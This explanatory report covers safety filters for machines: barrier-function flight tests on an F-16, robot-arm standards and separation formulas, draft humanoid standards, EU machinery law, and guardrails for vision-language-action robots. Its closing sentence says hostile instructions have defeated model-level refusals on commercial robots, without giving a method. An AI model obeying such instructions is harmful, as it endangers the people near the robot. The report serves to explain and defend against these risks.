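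In the altitude test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb above the upper limit and then tried to descend below the lower limit. The aircraft stayed within the band, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. As soon as the pilot steered away from a limit, λ dropped and the aircraft responded normally.

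In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at a virtual boundary. About 25 seconds in, the filter's commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the filter banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into the forbidden area. With λ near 1, the filter reduced those requests to small roll commands, and the aircraft held its course.

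The hardest tests combined the boundary, the altitude floor and a limit on g-force. In one, the aircraft flew along the boundary at a 75-degree bank while the pilot tried to turn across it. The pilot turned away, regained full control, and then came in again with the nose down, reaching the boundary and the floor at about the same time. The filter let the pilot pull up but limited the command to 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeated such attempts for ten minutes.

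The aircraft never crossed the boundary or an altitude limit, but it went past the g-force limits of 0.2 g and 4 g by fractions of a g when the pilot pulled hard. The software enforced these limits by capping the command, without a barrier function. The cap was based on the assumption that the aircraft would follow the command with a simple lag, but the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way. An excess of that size matters little at 4 g, which is well within what fighter pilots are used to, but it would matter at the limit of what the airframe can bear.

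The filter also had smaller problems. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot's push and the backup's correction alternately overpowered each other. The filter also stepped in earlier than necessary above the floor. In some tests it failed to prevent a rapid loss of speed, because its model left out changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limits, but they preferred to leave that control with the pilot. Van Wijk and colleagues offer another solution, computing at each moment the smallest λ that meets the barrier condition. In their simulation of a simple vehicle that stops at a line, the vehicle oscillated at the line under the fixed blending formula but not under the computed λ.

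All 14 tests succeeded by the team's own criteria. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety technology for robots, so he has an interest in the result. The number of tests is also small. By the arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths, 14 passes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 19% per test. The flights do show that the mathematics can work on a full-size fast jet with a drastically simplified model of its motion. As far as the team knows, nobody had tried this before.

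### From the F-16 to cars and robots

The guarantee applies to the filter's output, whether a person or a network produced the input, so in that respect the result should carry over to learned controllers. A pilot ordered to break the limits is probably a harsher test than a network trained to fly well. But the pilot knew about the filter, while a network trained without one may keep issuing commands that would break a limit, or end up in states that its training never covered. A driverless car also has no pilot to disengage the filter if it goes wrong, as the VISTA's pilot did at the end of one test.

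*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a barrier-function filter with a learned controller in simulation. A neural network flew a detailed model of the VISTA towards another aircraft, and the filter had to make it evade. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis of a planned flight test with two aircraft, sets out a sensible order for real flights. Every scenario runs in simulation first, and some flights test the filter with a scripted controller as well as with the neural network. This gives engineers a better chance of telling whether the filter or the network caused a problem.

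The filter's task was easier on the F-16 than it would be on a car in one important way. The aircraft's altitude was known and the boundary was set in software, so the filter did not have to detect anything, whereas a car's filter must. A car's brakes are also less predictable, for the reasons Koopman and colleagues gave in criticising Mobileye's rules. But a car can stop, so its backup manoeuvre is simple. Safety standards for robot arms use the stopping distance to set a minimum separation from people. A walking robot is more like the aircraft, since it may fall over if it freezes in mid-step.

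Smaller machines have already used such filters. Before the F-16 test, an earlier version of Guardrails brought a quadrotor drone flying at over 100 km/h to a stop in front of a virtual wall. A human piloted the drone, as with the F-16. *VertexCBF* (2026) reports ten trials in which a delivery robot moved among pedestrians without hitting anyone. The robot's filter used a neural network as its barrier function.

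### Switching to a backup controller

A filter can also switch controllers instead of adjusting commands gradually. In the older Simplex design, a complicated controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave the region from which a simple backup controller can still save it. The backup then takes over. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the switching rule, so the complicated controller can be of any kind.

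Fighter aircraft already carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system that works this way. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues note that flying a working aircraft into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities. Pilots may be disoriented or unconscious from high g-forces when this happens, so partial control would be of no use to them.

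In the example of the robot and the wall, the robot moves at 3 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². A Simplex monitor can wait until the robot is 5 m from the wall and then brake fully, while the barrier filter with a gain of 1 per second starts to slow it gently at 8 m. Simplex therefore leaves the controller alone for longer but intervenes more abruptly. Once the robot has slowed down, a Simplex system may also return control to a controller that immediately accelerates again, so that the robot lurches towards the wall. The filter on the F-16 lies between the two designs, and would be a Simplex system if λ could only be 0 or 1.

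### Computing the largest safe set

Neither method shows whether the machine is avoiding space it could safely use. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis does, by computing the largest possible safe set. It treats the problem as a search over everything the machine could do from each state, and assigns each state a value. If the model is right, a positive value means that some sequence of commands avoids a collision, and a negative value means that none does. For the robot and the wall, the stopping-distance formula gives the boundary between positive and negative values.

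The standard method computes these values on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. The robot at the wall has two quantities, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 points for each needs 10,000 values. The F-16 model has eight quantities and would need 10^16 values, which would fill 80 million gigabytes at eight bytes each.

Derajić (2026) points out another difficulty in his dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. The reachability calculation is too slow to repeat every time a moving robot sees a new arrangement of obstacles. He therefore trains neural networks on reachability solutions in advance, so the robot only has to evaluate the network. To limit the harm from training errors, the network learns only a correction for the robot's motion, which can never be negative. The software subtracts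 this correction from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle, so even a badly trained network cannot cause it to label the inside of a detected obstacle as safe. If the correction is too small, however, the software can still approve a speed from which the robot cannot stop.

Derajić's first four methods relied on a grid-based solver, which restricted them to simple robot models. The fifth uses no grid. For many machines the best evasive command is always an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering lock, so the software searches only sequences of extreme commands. This produced barrier functions for systems with up to 13 state variables. These learned functions are candidates, because training alone doesn't prove that they satisfy the barrier condition everywhere.

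### Wrong models and late detections

Every guarantee so far holds only if the machine moves as its model predicts. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 0.8 m/s² and the filter still uses 1 m/s², the filter will allow 3 m/s at 5 m from the wall, where the robot needs 5.6 m to stop. Using the lower figure prevents the crash, but the robot then drives more slowly even when its brakes are good. For the F-16's g-force limits, Singletary and colleagues suggest either capping the command a little below the true limit or using a better model of the actuators.

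A wrong model can also make a machine unstable even while the machine stays within its limits. Most research on model error considers only whether the state remains in the safe set, according to *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026). The paper calculates how much error in the filter's corrections a system can tolerate before becoming unstable. It covers linear systems with a single linear limit, so its results do not apply directly to a car on a slippery road.

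Errors in perception are harder to deal with. When an engineer knows how far off a distance measurement can be, the filter can add that amount to the margin, so a possible error of 0.2 m raises the 0.5 m margin to 0.7 m. But if the sensors detect a pedestrian late, the pedestrian may already be too close for any available command to meet the condition, in which case the quadratic program has no solution.

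The usual remedy, which the delivery robot in *VertexCBF* used, is to let the program violate the condition at a high penalty. The filter then still issues a command, chosen to keep the violation small. The robot completed ten trials without a collision, which is encouraging, but h went negative for short periods, during which the robot was outside the set that the safety guarantee covers. The robot also held each command constant until the next update, whereas the theory assumes continuous correction.

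### Robots that stop and never arrive

A filter can also keep a robot safe but stop it from completing its task. Suppose the goal lies directly behind a round pillar and the controller always steers straight for the goal. At the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle, which is the entire command, so the robot stops. Engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium. Here it is mostly harmless, because a slight nudge to one side lets the robot slide around the pillar.

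Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a nudge does not always free a robot stuck behind an obstacle. In their example, the robot must reach a goal 3 units from the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 units. The controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as errors along the line to the goal, so when the robot starts to move around the obstacle, the controller pulls it back. Even robots that start well away from the obstacle get stuck behind it. The paper's solution is to rotate the function that the controller uses to measure progress, so that the controller's pull never lines up exactly against the obstacle. In simulation, all the robots then reached the goal.

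Retuning the filter does not remove these points. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, proved that they lie on the edge of the safe set and stay in the same places whichever h and α describe that set. For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, the number of such points is odd, so there is always at least one. At best, there is only one, and a nudge frees the robot from it. The paper also constructs an obstacle with an inward curve that traps the robot under every controller that would otherwise reach the goal. In that case, improving the learned controller does not help, and the filter itself has to change.

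One such change, from Xue and Figueroa (2025) in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, adds a second rule to the optimisation that requires the robot to keep moving along the surface of an obstacle when it gets close. A robot that has driven into a U-shaped trap would normally stop at the bottom. *Proactive Local-Minima-Free Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates how the added rule makes it follow the wall until it is out. Xue and Figueroa prove that their robot reaches its goal, and they tested the method on real robots in crowds. The proof treats the robot as a point and assumes accurate knowledge of nearby obstacles. It also excludes situations where no command satisfies all the constraints, which a dense crowd can easily create.

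Robots can also trap one another. If two meet in a corridor, each robot's filter may stop it because the other is in the way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines this deadlock as a state in which every robot is stationary, every filtered command is zero, and no robot has cleared the area of conflict. The paper handles deadlock by merging the safety conditions for all pairs of robots into one function for the whole group, which robots with separate filters and no communication could not do.

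### When the filter makes the machine unstable

The most serious theoretical problem is that a filter may hold one quantity within its limit while another, which h leaves out, grows without bound, even though the original controller had kept it bounded. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which this can happen.

Their simplest example has three quantities: a position x₁ that must not go below zero, its speed x₂, and a third quantity x₃, which changes at the rate

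dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃

The controller can act only on the speed. When a = −1, x₃ tends to decay on its own, and the filter does no harm. When a = 1, x₃ tends to grow, and the controller can bring it back only by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative, which requires x₁ to fall quickly. The filter prevents this by keeping x₂ at or above −2x₁, so 3x₁ + x₂ can never be negative. Once x₃ is above zero, it grows exponentially whatever the controller requests. Without the filter, the same controller stabilises the system.

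Control engineers call a system minimum phase if its remaining quantities settle down while the controller holds the system's output fixed. Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to safety filters, which allow more freedom because they only have to keep h from going negative. For linear systems with one actuator, that freedom doesn't help, and the remaining quantities must be stable by themselves. If they are not, as in the example with a = 1, Choi and colleagues advise against using the filter.

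Other systems can be stabilised. The paper simulates a cart with a pole balanced on it, where the filter must keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. A plain filter does this by pushing the cart, which then drifts away. For a version of the machine that could also apply a torque to the pole, Choi and colleagues added a second condition to the optimisation to keep the cart's position and speed bounded. The pole then stayed within its limit, and the cart stopped drifting. These results assume actuators of unlimited strength, and the team acknowledges that real limits can make stabilisation harder.

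*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) provides a test that an engineer can run before installing a filter. While the filter is intervening, the machine follows different equations of motion, and the eigenvalues of those equations show whether disturbances die out or grow. If any eigenvalue is real and positive, disturbances keep growing from some starting states. With a single actuator, neither retuning the filter nor redesigning the controller changes that result. If all disturbances die out and the filtered and unfiltered equations pass a further compatibility check, the machine returns to its target from every starting state. In the paper, a standard controller passes the test on a model of a mid-size aircraft at 25,000 feet with its roll rate limited to about 23 degrees per second.

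The test leaves some linear systems undecided, and the paper gives two similar examples, one that settles and one that diverges. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) studies the narrower problem of which starting states still lead to the target in systems with only two state variables. A neural network is not a linear controller, so neither paper's results apply directly to the learned controllers that most need a filter. For those, engineers have to look for divergence in simulation and watch every state variable, including those the filter does not limit.

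## Safety standards for robot arms that work near people

Because a robot arm can usually stop in place, factories can use simpler safeguards than barrier functions. The arm stops or slows down when someone comes near, or it moves gently enough that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone. These limits work the same way whether an engineer programmed the arm's movements or a neural network chooses them.

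The requirements are in ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025), the international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published the current edition in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report. Part 1 is for companies that build robots, and Part 2 is for those that install them. The new edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for arms that share a workspace with people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* places most of the major improvements in Part 2, which now explicitly covers the tool, the parts the arm handles and the safeguards around it. An arm that is harmless while carrying foam blocks may be dangerous with a knife, so judging whether a robot is safe requires knowing its task.

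### Keeping people and arms apart

In the simplest method, a monitored stop, the arm stops before a person enters its workspace and stays still until the person leaves. Its motors may stay powered so that work can resume quickly, but a separate safety function monitors the joints and cuts the power if any of them moves. This suits jobs where a worker occasionally steps in to load a part. Hand guiding is a related method in which the worker leads the arm by a handle.

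Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm keep working while people walk around it. Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the arm must slow down or stop before that distance falls below a minimum. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop.

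| Term | Meaning | Example (m) |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 |
| S_r | Distance the arm covers before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 |
| S_s | Distance the arm covers while braking | 0.15 |
| C | Allowance for a hand or arm reaching in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 for all three allowances |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | included above |
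| Z_r | Uncertainty in the arm's own position | included above |
| S_p | Minimum separation | 1.09 |

The formula resembles Mobileye's following distance, except that the person never slows down. The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.09 m. The arm's position error hardly matters, since *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts it at about 0.1 mm.

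The figure of 1.6 m/s is a conventional walking speed, used when a system can't measure how fast someone is approaching. Somebody running at 3 m/s would reach the arm before it had stopped. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the separation, so a camera system that took 0.3 seconds to recognise a person would need 1.61 m. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s and brakes at the same rate, the separation falls to about 0.51 m. A well-designed system can therefore let people come closer by slowing the arm in stages, and stop it only when they come closer still.

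Many factories run the arm at one constant speed, set low enough to keep the worst possible collision at that workstation safe. This makes every cycle longer. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that locates people with neural networks and lets the arm speed up when every part of their bodies is far enough away. The system would save time, but if the network missed a person, the arm could speed up while that person was close to it.

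### Limits on contact force

Some jobs require a person and a robot arm to work within touching distance. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps how hard the arm can push. ISO/TS 15066 set separate caps for different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons for the chest and 65 for the face when the arm presses or traps someone. (Holding up a 14 kg weight takes about 140 newtons.) For a brief bump that leaves the person free to move away, it doubled the chest limit to 280 newtons but kept the face limit at 65.

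The standards also limit pressure, because the same force hurts more through a small area. These limits came from experiments in which researchers pressed a probe against volunteers at 29 points on the body until it began to hurt. Experiments that injure people would be unethical, so the method assumes that pain starts well before injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, made the same assumption when they measured pain in 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body. Because they tested only men, it is unclear how well the results apply to women.

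A collision within the limits can still hurt. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the representative value is the third quartile of the measurements, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain by that level. In the paper's own tests, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, and the most people could bear was above them. Very few of the volunteers who endured as much as they could had even minor bruises, which is some evidence that the limits prevent injury.

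The doubled limit for brief bumps also has some experimental support. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that the pain threshold for an impact is typically about twice the threshold for pinching. However, most studies have tested only pinching or clamping, and the paper's own impact trial covered two body locations and two contact surfaces.

An installer has to turn the force limit into a speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring that has to absorb the energy of the collision:

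v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The robot's effective mass is the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. For an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load, m_R is 15 kg. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. With F at 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.54 m/s. A 10 kg load would reduce that to 0.48 m/s. Both speeds are slow for a factory robot, which is why force-limited arms mostly do light work.

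### What "safety-rated" means

All three methods fail if the part that measures the speed, distance or force fails. Engineers call a function safety-rated when they have shown that it is unlikely to fail dangerously. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to work when someone needs it. Engineers grade these functions by performance level, from a (the weakest) to e. Level d, the usual level for industrial arms, allows one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. At the worse end of that range, an arm that runs 4,000 hours a year would average one such failure every 250 years.

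The 2025 edition relaxes this requirement for Class 1 robots, which, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, are too weak to pose a significant hazard and usually need only level b. That level allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or one in 25 years at 4,000 hours of use a year. The standard specifies how to test the maximum force of a robot in this class, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. The great majority of industrial arms are in Class 2 and must still meet the higher requirements.

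Engineers usually reach level d with redundant channels. Two sensors measure the position of each joint, two processors compare the results, and either processor can cut the motor power. If one sensor sticks, the readings disagree and the arm stops. The design must also guard against common-cause failures, such as a voltage spike that destroys both processors at once.

This kind of redundancy does little to catch a neural network's mistakes. If one copy misses a crouching worker in an image, an identical copy on a second processor will miss the worker too, and the comparison will show agreement. Two networks with different training would be better, but they could still share the weakness if neither had seen many crouching workers.

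Testing a network to level d is also slow. Showing with 95% confidence that a network fails dangerously less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without such a failure, by the arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths. A hundred workstations running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and retraining the network would make its failure rate uncertain again.

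For these reasons, installers normally keep the network outside the safety-rated layer. The network generates the movements, while a separate safety controller enforces limits on speed, position and force, and a certified laser scanner detects people nearby. The safety layer is usually cruder than the F-16's filter because it stops the arm instead of adjusting its commands.

Neural networks may eventually qualify for a safety rating. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that technologies which once fell short of safety requirements have sometimes met them several years later. An unrated network can also help if it can only make the arm move more cautiously. For example, it could slow the arm when it detects someone walking over, while the scanner still forces a stop at the minimum distance. The network's mistakes would then usually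 delay the work without removing the scanner's protection.

### Accidents and hazards outside the limits

In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Alabama, went into a robot station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot started up and crushed her. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration found that the company had failed to use lockout, the procedure in which workers cut and padlock a machine's power before they go in. Ajin later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over her death. The robot had resumed its normal cycle, so a better controller would probably have made no difference.

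In November 2023, a robot in South Korea that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets gripped a technician who was inspecting its sensor and pressed him against the conveyor, killing him. Police suspected that the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box. A safety-rated scanner avoids that mistake by stopping the arm when anything enters the zone around it, but maintenance often requires someone to be inside that zone with the power on.

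Even when every safety function works and an arm's speed and force stay within their limits, the arm can drop what it is carrying. A 5 kg casting that falls 1.5 m lands with about 74 joules of energy, whereas the chest limit in the collision formula corresponds to about 1.6 joules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires that a machine not drop a piece it is holding when the power fails. A gripper held shut by a spring can meet that requirement, but the spring won't prevent a drop if a learned controller miscalculates the table's position and opens the gripper.

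Force limits alone don't protect people from sharp tools, which concentrate force on a small area. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 range from 110 to 300 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the part of the body. If an arm pushes a screwdriver with a tip of one square millimetre at 100 newtons, which is below the force limit for the chest, the pressure is 10,000 newtons per square centimetre. Since the arm's sensors measure force, not pressure, the installer has to know about the screwdriver in advance and cover it, or keep people away. This is harder when a learned controller can pick up any tool it finds on the bench.

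The arm may also pick up the wrong object. If a worker asks for water and the arm gently hands over a bottle of solvent, limits on speed, distance and force will not stop it. Preventing this requires software that can detect dangerous instructions or plans.

### Walking robots and the draft ISO 25785-1

Stopping is much less safe for a two-legged robot, which has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If a safety controller cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. This makes it difficult to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirement that an emergency stop work "without creating additional risks".

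In a report on humanoid standards, IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. The proposal for a new ISO standard lists gaps in three existing ones: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories.

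Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a trade show in 2025 that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots". Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) explains the term. Cooperative safety only requires that a person and a robot can be in the same place, while in collaborative work they can also touch the same object at the same time. Wise also said that humanoid makers can't simply copy wheeled warehouse robots, which stay safe by never touching anything, because a humanoid has to handle things to be useful.

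In September 2026, Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (2026). Kneeling is a sensible substitute for stopping, because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. But kneeling takes time, and the separation formula requires more distance the longer the robot takes. If a robot needed 1.5 seconds to kneel after the same 0.1-second reaction, a person walking towards it would cover 2.56 m before it finished, compared with 0.64 m for the arm in the example.

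There is no finished standard for certifying industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists the draft, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, which means the responsible committee is still reviewing the text. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before the middle of 2028. Novanta, which supplies robot components, belongs to the working group, and an employee of the robot manufacturer Agility was the project leader in the US delegation. Manufacturers know the machines best, but they also have an interest in requirements their own robots can meet.

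Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not in homes. A planned second part will deal with installation. China may regulate a wider range of settings. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced plans for nine mandatory national standards on humanoids, including one each on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The ethics standard is a response to the spread of humanoids into elder care, childcare and homes. So far the ministry has only invited comments, from 3 to 9 December, on the plan to write these standards.

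### Machine learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union allows machine learning inside the safety layer, but requires an independent body to assess it before sale. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive that now governs machine safety. It covers robot arms, but not ordinary road vehicles. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that need this independent assessment. Two of them are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in.

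The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A narrow reading would cover only systems that keep learning after installation and would exclude networks with fixed weights. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* applies the term more broadly, to AI-based safety systems in general. The broad reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a network that has stopped learning can still fail to detect a person.

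Both categories apply only when the learned part performs a safety function. If a network picks brackets out of a bin and a conventional scanner protects the workers, the network does not trigger the outside assessment. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep networks out of the safety layer.

The regulation also limits what a self-evolving machine may do, whether or not its safety functions use learning. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The movement limit suits a robot arm because a safety controller can enforce a boundary in space, but the task limit is harder to enforce for a robot that accepts spoken instructions.

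A second law, the EU's AI Act, would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, takes machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and requires the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the aim in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as reorganising the obligations without dropping them, but adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

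Trade unionists are less confident. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years, and that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. But part of the delay would probably have happened even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act, because the same omnibus also set 2 August 2028 as the starting date for the rules on high-risk AI in other regulated products. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements will apply from January 2027 in any case.

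Ståhl and Romani make a stronger point about what happens after an accident. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation will require software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to record data on their decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that the data is kept for a year. But the records are required only so that a national authority can check compliance, on reasoned request. The regulation gives injured workers and their safety representatives no right to see them.

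## Robots driven by vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot motions. Limits on distance and force apply the same way whether a robot is handling a bottle of water or a bottle of solvent, which matters more when the robot uses such a model to take spoken requests and pick up whatever seems to match. A prominent model of this kind is Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind launched in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the current version in November 2026 as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model.

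### From an instruction to a motion

If someone asks a robot running DeepMind's vision-language-action model to hang a mug on a hook, the robot passes its camera images and the request to the model. The model started as a version of Gemini trained on text and pictures, so it already connected the word "mug" with what mugs look like. To teach it to move, DeepMind had operators steer robot arms by remote control through thousands of hours of tasks, and training adjusted the network until its movements resembled the operators'.

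*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first version of the system, in which a large network ran in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot turned its output into short bursts of joint commands. The delay from image to command was about a quarter of a second. Each burst contained several commands, so the robot still received about 50 a second, enough for smooth motion. But a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.4 m in a quarter of a second, and the commands already under way don't adjust for that movement.

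Longer jobs need a plan, so DeepMind pairs the action model with a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER (for "embodied reasoning"). The July 2026 version, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), processes live video, breaks a job such as clearing a table into steps, and calls the action model as a software tool to carry out each step. It outputs text and does not move the robot's joints itself.

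The reasoning model is still poor at judging how much of a task is complete. When DeepMind had it sort video frames into five levels of completion, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another test, it had to identify the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is long enough to overfill a cup.

### What the robots can do

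Version 2.5 manipulates objects much better than its predecessors. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at moving a hanging mug to a table from 29% to 75%. Success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to 52%, so the robot still fails about half the time.

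The best evidence from outside a laboratory is a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order required on the line. The reasoning model tracked the job and version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind reported a success rate of 96% but not the number of attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The rate is hard to interpret without that number, because 24 successes in 25 attempts would be compatible with a true rate from about 80% to nearly 100%, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow it to between about 95% and 97%.

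It is also unclear what counts as one success. If each bracket counts separately and errors are independent, all five brackets in a container would be placed correctly only about 82% of the time. A misplaced bracket is mostly a nuisance, but the same error rate would be alarming in a kitchen or a pharmacy.

The reasoning model can also direct a robot through its existing software. In a demonstration that Hansen and Xu describe, ER 2 called the navigation and arm-movement functions of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, and Spot fetched a snack on request.

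### Harm without a collision

A robot that puts away the shopping might set a leaking bottle of bleach beside an uncovered salad. It could do this while moving slowly, gripping lightly and staying more than five metres from anyone, and so satisfy every limit in the standards for industrial arms. The danger comes from what the objects are and what people will do with them later. Roboticists call avoiding such harm semantic safety, because it depends on the meaning of a scene as well as its geometry.

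Actions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in the wrong order. *EMBGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for robots' plans, gives the example of a robot that has to clean a kitchen sink containing an electric blender. The robot soaks a sponge and is about to wipe the sink when the guardrail flags an electrical risk, so the robot moves the blender to the worktop before wiping. The safe plan and the dangerous one contain the same three actions. The example comes from IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks.

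Nobody could list all these hazards in advance. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls the commonsense constraints of human surroundings "innumerable", which is the main argument for using a learned model as the guardrail, since it was trained on text about bleach, blenders and much else. But such a guardrail has the same weakness as the controller, because nobody can check it line by line.

A robot must also respond sensibly to the hazards it recognises. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether a model picks the right kind of response. Given a single image, the model may refuse, ask a question, or go ahead under stated constraints, among other options. Given a sequence of images from a job in progress, it may also try to recover or call for a person. For example, if bleach has already spilled, refusing to continue does not help, and smearing it around with a dry cloth may make matters worse.

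### DeepMind's layers of protection

DeepMind's first layer of safety is training. The reasoning models inherit Gemini's general policies against harmful content, and DeepMind has trained them further on questions about physical safety, such as whether an action in a picture could hurt someone. This training is meant to make the models decline dangerous requests or propose safer ways to carry them out. The effect of the extra training is unclear, because the specially trained reasoning model and the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash got similar safety scores in the first *Gemini Robotics* report.

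Developers can add written rules at this stage. Roboticists asked in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into a robot objected that the laws "are in English", according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Language models have removed that obstacle. A "constitution" in the paper is a list of plain-language rules that the developer puts at the start of the model's prompt. Software can amend the rules after finding cases where they give the wrong answer. For one constitution, this raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%.

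These layers can fail under pressure. Hostile instructions have defeated model-level refusals, including on commercial robots.

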